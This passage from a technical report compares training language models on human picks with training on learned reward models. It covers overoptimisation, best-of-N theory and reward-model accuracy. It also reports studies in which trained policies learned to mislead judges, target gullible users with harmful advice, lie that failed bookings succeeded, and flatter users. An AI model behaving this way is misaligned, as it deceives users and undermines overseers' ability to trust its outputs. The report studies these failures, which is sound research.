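| None (starting policy) | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the human-picked winners | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning on winners picked by a reward model | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 with a reward model, no further training | 50.7% |
| PPO with a reward model | 55.1% |

Fine-tuning on the human winners made the policy about six points worse, and PPO made it about eleven points better. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two methods.

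But the comparison put fine-tuning on winners at a disadvantage. With two responses to choose from, even perfectly consistent picks would move the policy by only 0.19 nats. Fine-tuning also used only one round of picks, while PPO kept sampling new responses and used 20,000 extra prompts. Some of PPO's lead may come from length, because the crowdworkers preferred longer answers. Choosing among 16 responses with the reward model raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, and PPO's responses were even longer.

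Imitation may also be part of the problem. Fine-tuning on the reward model's top-scoring responses recovered little of the improvement that came from showing users those responses directly. More supervised training did not help in general. A model trained on 52,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 had a win rate of only 40.7%. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a learned reward model may be important. Yet in a parallel experiment with simulated raters, DPO matched PPO at 46.8% without a separate reward model.

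*SuperHF* (2023), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning with a reward model raised the average score only marginally after LLaMA 7B had been fine-tuned on chosen responses. Those responses came from 49,516 pairs that were also part of the reward model's training data. However, a reward model rather than people scored the results. The base model also had no earlier training as an assistant, so the chosen responses had to teach it how to answer questions too.

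OpenAI's switch from FeedME for text-davinci-002 to PPO for text-davinci-003 is at best weak evidence about what a learned reward model adds. OpenAI did not present the two models as a controlled comparison, and reward models may also have influenced FeedME's training data.

There still seems to be no clean test of what a learned reward model adds. In such a test, people would pick among several responses to each prompt, all sampled from the same starting policy. Researchers would use those picks both to fine-tune the policy on the winners and to train a reward model, keeping the prompts and number of rounds the same. Different people would then judge the results without knowing which method produced each response.

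### How accurate are reward models?

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to test reward models on 1,865 prompts. In five of its six parts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The sixth part has prompts with several correct answers and uses a different scoring rule. The best reward model in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. The model still ranked second in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026).

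These scores measure how well a reward model identifies correct responses, not how well it predicts human picks. On another test, three older reward models listed by Wang and colleagues picked the response a person had preferred, out of two, only 60% to 63% of the time. Raters often disagree, so even a perfect model of their average judgement would score far below 100%.

A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses, and the quality of the chosen responses correlated strongly (0.87) with the reward models' benchmark scores. The relationship was much weaker in PPO training. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, while some with high scores produced poor policies because they and the policy started from different versions of the language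 model.

Many recent reward models write a critique before giving a verdict. With only two responses to choose from, such a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and training then reinforces the faulty critique. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 12,000 examples that included critiques written by people. A second model learned from these which points a good critique should cover. The reward model received a reward only when its verdict was right, with a bonus if its critique covered those points correctly. This improved its accuracy on all seven benchmarks tested. The method also gives developers a way to use raters' written reasons.

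A reward model that scores better on a benchmark may not train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), reward models that reasoned before answering were more accurate than those that answered at once, but usually trained worse policies. Increasing the reward model's size did improve the policy, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. Another learned model judged the policies in these experiments, so people might rank them differently.

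## Does direct choice escape the errors of a reward model?

A policy trained directly on people's choices has no reward model to exploit, but it can still exploit people's mistakes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), complained that RLHF rewards what looks good to people rather than what solves the problem, and that the policy soon learns to game the reward model. Removing the reward model addresses only the second complaint. Even then, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from using a human judge, because people can practically compare only a few responses, and choosing among a few limits the damage from any judge's mistakes.

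### How overoptimisation happens

A reward model is fairly accurate on responses like those that people judged, but it becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Overrating becomes more common as the policy drifts, and eventually further training favors overrated responses more than good ones. The score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't notice the problem.

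*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways in which this can happen. In the mildest, the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in score is real and half is noise. The same reduction applied to the noisy rater in the earlier model of human picks. The score overstates the improvement, but the true quality never falls.

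A fall in quality must have another cause. Suppose longer answers were better in the reward model's training data, so it learned to reward length. The policy may then write answers so long that the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind, on responses unlike the training data, to explain most of the decline in their experiments. A human judge should do better here, because someone reading an overlong answer can see that it is too long.

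### The curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Tracking the decline would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

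If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so it takes four times as much KL divergence to lose the whole gain as to reach the peak.

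With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among four responses raises the gold score by 0.64, and choosing among about 150 raises it by 1, the maximum. The gain falls to 0.81 with 10,000 responses and to zero with 24 million. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. At equal proxy scores, the two methods gave much more similar results, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how strongly different methods optimize against a reward model. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though the team warn that this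 result may depend on their settings.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved results, but training four times on the same data did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

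A developer could also use the formula to estimate the gain from replacing the reward model during training. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold score should be βd log k higher than with a single reward model. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, which the team did not test.

All of this describes how one network predicts another. Nathan Lambert objects in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF* that public research on overoptimisation relies on simulated judges. Two reward models built in similar ways may also share mistakes, which would make the proxy look safer than it is. In the AlpacaFarm experiment described earlier, human judges liked responses that a reward model chose from 1,024 samples no better than those it chose from 16. This is consistent with quality levelling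 off, but doesn't show that it falls.

### What later experiments found

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. According to their theory, the average gain in quality over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no more information to draw on.

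If p is 1, 5,000 comparisons support 9.2 nats of optimisation and 300,000 support 13.3. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, sixty times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 20%. In experiments with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, a law of this form fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

This limit applies to direct training too, because the proof covers any way of using the comparisons, with or without a reward model. But the theory treats the quality of each response as unrelated to the quality of the others. A real network can learn from one bad answer that similar answers are bad, so the exact limit may not hold in practice.

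DPO doesn't escape overoptimisation, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, measured by GPT-4's verdicts instead of the gold score. This makes sense because DPO's implicit reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, and those scores can be wrong. Training on human comparisons thus differs from having a person judge what the policy currently writes.

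Fine-tuning on winning responses doesn't escape a reward model's errors if the reward model picks the winners. *SuperHF* repeatedly fine-tuned a policy on a reward model's top choice. Without a KL penalty, the policy's outputs became more alike, which the paper treated as a sign of reward hacking. Adding the penalty lowered the reward slightly and made the outputs much less alike.

Overoptimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved on a separate medical benchmark until about step 240, reaching 31.2%. Its benchmark score had fallen by step 600, while its score on the training rubric climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score on a separate evaluation fell 22 points from its peak.

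A model can get worse even when its KL divergence stays small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% correct on 84 test questions between steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose and the logged divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. By the end of training, the model cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote 86 more words per answer. On a larger test, it got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. The total divergence may be larger than the logged figure suggests, because software for this kind of training often logs an average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.007 nats per token would add up to 1.4 nats.

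### Why the tail of the error matters

Best-of-N returns the response with the highest score, so its success depends on how well the judge does at the very top. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of responses almost half the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true quality of the winner as

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

where Q(u) is the average true quality of responses whose score beats a fraction u of the others. The weight N·u^(N−1) is the factor by which picking changes each response's probability, as derived earlier. If Q rises all the way to u = 1, more samples always help. If Q turns down near the top, more samples may eventually do harm.

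The shape of Q depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Under a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9. If the density instead falls with the fourth power of the error's size, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer. When errors are normal, a response with an extreme score is probably good, because a good response needs a slightly smaller error to reach that score and smaller errors are much more common. Heavy-tailed errors make an extreme score almost useless as evidence of quality, because the slightly smaller error is only a little more common.

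Gui and colleagues prove that if quality has a maximum and errors are independent of quality, the quality of best-of-N responses approaches that maximum as N grows when the errors are normally distributed. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, quality levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually falls back to the average for an unselected response, because the selected response is then simply the one with the largest error.

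*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can't reliably prevent this in reinforcement learning. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's responses comes to be one that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points. This raises the average score by at least about 1 point. If the reference model produces such a response once in a billion times, the change adds only 0.013 nats of KL divergence. The same change would add about 1 nat if the errors followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 500 nats if they followed a standard normal distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can therefore reach any score with almost no KL divergence while being no better than the reference model.

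Best-of-N would need at least a million samples to make such a change, because going from one in a billion to one in 1,000 multiplies the probability by a million, and best-of-N can multiply a probability by at most N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not.

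Best-of-N also ignores the size of a score and uses only its rank. If one response in a million scores 20 points higher than all the others, and β is 1, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives that response 99.8% of the time. Under best-of-4, its share is at most four in a million. This protection applies whether a person or a reward model chooses among the four responses.

Heavy tails don't seem to explain the declines that researchers have observed so far. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They suspect instead that errors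 depend on quality, so that the responses the reward model greatly overrates tend to be bad ones.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that even normally distributed reward model errors can make accuracy decline as the number of samples grows, if the errors vary more among incorrect answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct. The reward model's scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. It scores a correct answer above an incorrect one 71% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers raises the share of correct ones from 50% to about 65%, but picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 lowers it to about 6%, because nearly all of the highest scores belong to incorrect answers.

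Such failures seem uncommon at moderate N. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward models and tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, and found failures at the top of the ranking only in code generation. They also had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to maths problems. When the models saw both question and answer, none chose significantly worse as N grew. When they saw only the answers, one model did best at N = 4 and lost six percentage points by N = 256. A test with 256 answers can't rule out a decline at 10,000.

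Drawing more samples can also let through more responses that aren't good enough. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that when an ordinary reward model chose the response, the number of inadequate responses accepted more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. A reward model trained only on comparisons can't determine whether even the best response is good enough.

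### Is best-of-N a good way to use an imperfect judge?

Two analyses reach apparently opposite conclusions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by average true reward. Let ε be the typical size of the reward model's errors on the reference model's responses (their root mean square). Let C measure how much more likely a better policy's responses are under that policy than under the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most roughly

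$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because selection can make overrated responses up to N times as likely.

With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at about N = 86, where it is 0.14. At N = 10,000 the second term alone is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows with the square root of N in some cases, and that a more cautious selection method can achieve a loss of about ε√C, or 0.02 in this example, which best-of-N can't guarantee for any N. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose with N and then fell.

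In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response beats a new one sampled from the reference model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks a random pair of responses. Best-of-N with the right N is as good as any method by these measures, up to a logarithmic factor.

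The two results are compatible. In the cases where best-of-N does poorly in the earlier analysis, a few rare responses have very high rewards, which add a lot to the average reward but little to the win rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and best-of-N does well on both. Win rate is a reasonable measure when mistakes are about equally serious, but a bad one for the earlier example of medicine storage and doses, where one comparison matters far more than the other.

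Both analyses find that best-of-N becomes vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the possible loss grows in proportion to N times the reward model's error rate on pairs. They propose choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of responses instead, the same rule as Taylor's quantilizer.

Both proofs also apply to a person with stable opinions, who still ranks some pairs wrongly. A larger N gives those mistakes more influence, as it does with a reward model's.

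### The same judges with four responses and with 10,000

Suppose one response in 10,000 is garbled text that any reader would reject but the reward model scores above everything else. Another one in 10,000 contains a persuasive mistake, and people prefer that response to every correct answer. The reward model learned from people, so it ranks that response above everything except the garbled text. All other responses are acceptable. The table shows how often each judge picks a bad response.

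| Judge | Choosing among 4 | Choosing among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.08% (half garbled, half persuasive mistakes) | 86% (63% garbled, 23% persuasive mistakes) |
| Person | 0.04% (all persuasive mistakes) | 63% (all persuasive mistakes) |

In practice, people choose among a few responses, while a reward model may judge thousands. In this example, most of the safety of human choice comes from that smaller number. A person fails 0.04% of the time with four responses and 63% with 10,000, while the reward model fails 0.08% of the time with four and 86% with 10,000.

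Under other assumptions, the human judge would account for more of the benefit. If no responses contained persuasive mistakes, the person would never pick a bad one, however long the list. If one response in ten were garbled, the reward model would pick a garbled one 34% of the time even when choosing among only four. Whether a person or a reward model chooses therefore matters even at small N if the reward model often overrates bad responses, but matters mainly under strong selection if it rarely does.

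Repeated training can select as strongly as one choice among thousands of responses, with much less reading. By the rule given earlier, seven rounds of choosing among four responses are equivalent to one choice among 16,384. The seven rounds require reading 28 responses per prompt, while reading even 10,000 would take 167 hours at a minute each, which nobody will do. If people always preferred the persuasive mistake and the policy learned the distribution of winners exactly, the mistake's share of responses would grow from 0.01% to 81% over the seven rounds. A developer who relies on small N for safety loses most of that protection after a few rounds.

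With people choosing, the garbled text would never spread over those same seven rounds. They read the policy's current samples in every round, so they can reject a new kind of nonsense as soon as it appears. A fixed reward model would favour the garbled text in each round, and the text's share would reach the same 81%. The advantage of direct choice comes from the human judge rather than from weak selection, and it remains however many rounds the developer runs.

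Even a person who reads every sample doesn't see everything the policy might produce. Fine-tuning on one set of prompts also changes the answers to other prompts, and the network may generalise from the picks in unintended ways. New picks can correct these changes only if the developer samples answers to the affected prompts.

### What a quick choice leaves out

A person's choice is itself a stand-in for a more careful judgement, such as the one a research group might reach about a single answer with unlimited time and help.

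In Gao's overoptimisation curves, the gold judge stands in for the labelers who supply the comparisons, so a falling gold score shows that the policy has exploited the difference between a reward model and those labelers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between people's labels and what they want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Scores from careful judges could therefore start to fall while the gold score was still rising. Training directly on people's picks prevents only the decline that appears in the gold score.

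Very little is known about how people judge the responses that would rank highest in a long list. The agreement rates reported earlier are for ordinary responses, and people who judge those well may not judge the highest-ranked ones well. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, a judge with a rank accuracy of 83% still chose worse responses as N grew, because its errors were largest for the worst responses. If people's errors follow a similar pattern, for example because the most persuasive answers are often wrong, a high agreement rate would not reveal it.

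## Can a response win the choice without being better?

A response can win because the person choosing misses its flaws or likes them. The rater makes this mistake, so it can affect a policy trained with or without a reward model. This report has already mentioned two studies of such mistakes, in which Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization policies on labelers' picks and Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. Two other studies trained policies directly on feedback from simulated people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rewarded policies with simulated users' ratings, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) fine-tuned policies on the messages that simulated audiences chose.

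| Study | Judgements used in training | Learned reward model? | Judges of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | People's picks among four summaries | Yes | People |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | People's earlier judgements | Yes | People |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Two simple tests that resemble people's own checks | No | People |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | No | Language models |
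| El and Zou | Simulated people's choices between two messages | No | Simulated people, and real people in one test |

None of these studies trained a policy directly on real people's choices. Two involved real people but had an intermediate step between them and the policy, and two trained directly on feedback from language models instead of people.

### Copied summaries

Labelers preferred the copied summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' trained policy to human-written ones. They also preferred a baseline that involved no training, which was simply the first three sentences of the text. It beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news articles, slightly more often than the trained policy did. It also beat the trained policy, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The preference for copied text therefore came from the labelers, and fine-tuning directly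 on their choices would have rewarded copying too.

People's preference for copied summaries partly rewarded a real advantage in accuracy. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Another policy, which had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, copied only 6% and 30% of the time, respectively, and lost 80% and 74% of comparisons with the first policy. Only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate, far fewer than for the first policy.

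Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the quick checks for copying mentioned earlier, rather than accuracy, explain why copied text also beat summaries by human writers. Still, the opening of a news article is a decent summary. It overlapped more with the human-written summaries than the trained policy's summaries did, scoring 31.6 compared with 28.7.

The same pool of labelers also evaluated the finished policy. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such an evaluation can show a policy has learned what the labelers reward, but not that the labelers reward the right thing.

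### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks in which they could check correctness but a person in a hurry could easily misjudge it. In the first, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. A reward model scored the result. The reward model had learned either from people's judgements of similar arguments or from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

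In the second task, the policy wrote programs. Participants in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers used no reward model and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

People then judged one output at a time, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the model was trained, although correctness had barely improved. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the one based on Chatbot Arena. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%.

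The judges spent slightly longer on the new programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the policy now produced errors that their checks missed. Its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors that people look for first. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

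People gave no feedback during this training, so the experiment can't show directly what their own choices would have taught, but the programming task comes close. People's verdicts correlated almost as strongly with the two-test rule (0.59) as with one another's (0.63), and less strongly with actual correctness (0.49). Training on people's own verdicts would therefore have given the policy a similar signal. Because people accepted the misleading programs at the end, they would probably have rewarded them during training too.

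Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true goal, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the policies learned to mislead because of flaws in the training signal, not simply because they went through reinforcement learning.

### Users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues had language models play users who rated a chatbot's replies. The ratings served directly as the reward, and in each round the chatbot trained on its best- and worst-rated conversations. In one setting, users talked about a harmful habit such as gambling or drinking, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. It identified them from background information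 in the prompt. This information usually described them as gullible, but the chatbot learned to target them even without that description. After training, it scored about the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

In another setting, users couldn't see when the chatbot's booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking.

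In an appendix, Williams and colleagues describe expert iteration, the version closest to training on winners. In each round, they fine-tuned the policy only on the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, but they changed methods because training was slower and less reliable. A policy can therefore learn to manipulate users without a learned reward model and without training on the losing responses.

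Expert iteration still differs from having each user pick among N responses, because it ranks conversations with different users against each other. In most of the main experiments, the researchers sampled one conversation per starting point and used the best-rated sixteenth as positive examples. Under such a rule, if 2% of users rate harmful replies very highly, they can supply far more than 2% of the positive examples. If every user instead picked among four replies, those users would supply exactly 2% of the winners. The policy could still learn to treat them differently, but from fewer examples.

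The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so the results don't measure how common such people are. But they suggest that training on users' choices carries a risk that training on hired labelers' choices mostly avoids. A policy normally has no information about the labeler who will judge its response, so a trick has to work on labelers in general. But when users judge replies to their own messages, the prompt often reveals what they want to hear.

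### Fine-tuning on the winning message

El and Zou tested fine-tuning on winners in its simplest form. 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news events. In each task, the model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or events. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each chose one of the two messages, and the model trained once on the messages that the majority preferred. Both models had instructions to stay truthful.

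Another language model, GPT-4o, checked new messages for five kinds of problem. The last column shows the change when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies.

| Problem | Policy | Before | After | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% | +8.5% |
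| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% | +10.7% |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | +24.5% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | +6.2% | +14.3% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | −12.0% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% | +2.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | +5.6% | −13.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | +26.5% | −7.7% |
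| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% | −11.9% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% | −25.1% |

With the first audience, nine of the ten rates rose, and the rate of disinformation in Llama's posts fell. Most of the changes involved few messages. Out of 1,024 test pitches, the number of misleading ones rose from about 9 to 15 for Qwen and from about 23 to 25 for Llama. Chance could easily produce these differences. The clearest rise was in Qwen's posts with disinformation, from about 17 to 41.

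With the second audience, five of the ten rates fell, including both rates for disinformation in posts. Misrepresentation and populism rose again for both policies. The experiment is therefore better evidence that choices reward exaggerated and populist language than that they reward deception in general. El and Zou acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment, so a rise in it isn't always a fault.

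If the policy learns exactly the distribution of winners, one round of choices between two messages should at most double how often a flaw occurs. Disinformation in Qwen's posts became 2.4 times as common. Either chance inflated this figure, or fine-tuning changed the policy in some way beyond imitating the winners.

The trained policies also won less often than perfect imitation would predict. If choices between two messages are consistent, a policy that matched the distribution of winners would beat the policy it started from 67% of the time. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% of the time and Qwen's only 50.1%. Qwen's pitches thus became no more persuasive overall, even though a larger share of them contained misrepresentation.

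In a second version of the experiment, the policy also learned to predict the reasons that audience members wrote for their choices. Its messages won slightly more often than those of the first version, and the problems increased by similar amounts on average. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Real people chose the Llama policy's sales pitches from this version over the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Tactics learned from a simulated audience therefore also worked on people, but this test did not measure whether false claims were the reason.

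The simulated buyers saw only the two pitches and could not tell when a pitch made up a material. El and Zou point out that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize such claims.

### Sycophancy

People may also choose a response because they enjoy its flaw. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One affirmed the person's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. The affirming chatbot was the one 54.6% of people most wanted to keep talking to, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

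Real people made these choices, with no reward model involved. Whether the choices were mistakes depends on the developer's goal. In another part of the study, people rated the affirming chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but no higher for practical information. A developer could therefore accept the choices as they are if the goal is to offer comfort, but not if it is to offer good advice.

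Some harm may also appear only later. After three weeks, people who had used the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). A person who chooses right after a short conversation can't take such later effects into account.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar conflict between approval and later effects. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility. The paper's 2025 preprint reports that people nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. The paper also found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

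People don't necessarily give higher ratings to a model that flatters them more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one flattered mildly and one flattered strongly. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing each version towards wrong answers. The accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly flattering one 9%. Among people who discussed policy or worked on emails, the accurate version got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the others, but the flattering versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one.

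The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so flattery may have added little. But the neutral chatbot in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues was designed to avoid agreeing. People may therefore penalize a lack of agreement more than they reward extra flattery. But Naveed and Fain's participants each used only one version, so small differences between versions were hard to detect.

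Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward increases sycophancy. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that endorse the user's belief. At the start of training, this share changes at a rate of

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,r)=p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where a is 1 for responses that endorse the belief and 0 for all others, and the two averages are the mean rewards of the two groups. Sycophancy grows if the responses that agree have the higher average reward, even if many individual ones score badly.

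The formula also applies to training on picks from many candidates. As shown earlier, t rounds of such picks produce a policy proportional to ρe^(tr), where r is the value the person places on a response. If 30% of responses agree with the user and people value them 0.5 more on average than the rest, the first round raises the share of agreeing responses by roughly 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points. A reward model can widen or narrow this gap in average value, but sycophancy grows even without a reward model if people prefer agreement.

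Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing, a penalty for agreement that the developer subtracts from the reward. Fine-tuning on winners doesn't use a learned reward, so a developer would have to remove or reweight some of the winners instead.

### Length and formatting

Real people seem to have a modest preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it in more than 127,000 votes between pairs of responses on Compar:IA, controlling for which model wrote each response. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in length with 8% higher odds. Between otherwise equal responses, the one with more bold text would win 52.6% of the time and the longer one 52%, instead of 50%. Variety of vocabulary, which people can notice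 only by reading, had a stronger association, at 17% higher odds.

These are associations, and they don't necessarily reflect a mistake. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can help a reader find the main point. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking of 116 models for all the measured features, 36 models moved by at least ten places. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better.

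Two smaller analyses also found that the effect on people is limited. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose were only slightly longer and more positive in tone than the ones they rejected. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of responses with and without formatting such as headings and lists, and preferred the formatted version in 57% of their verdicts. With only 60 verdicts, this could be chance.

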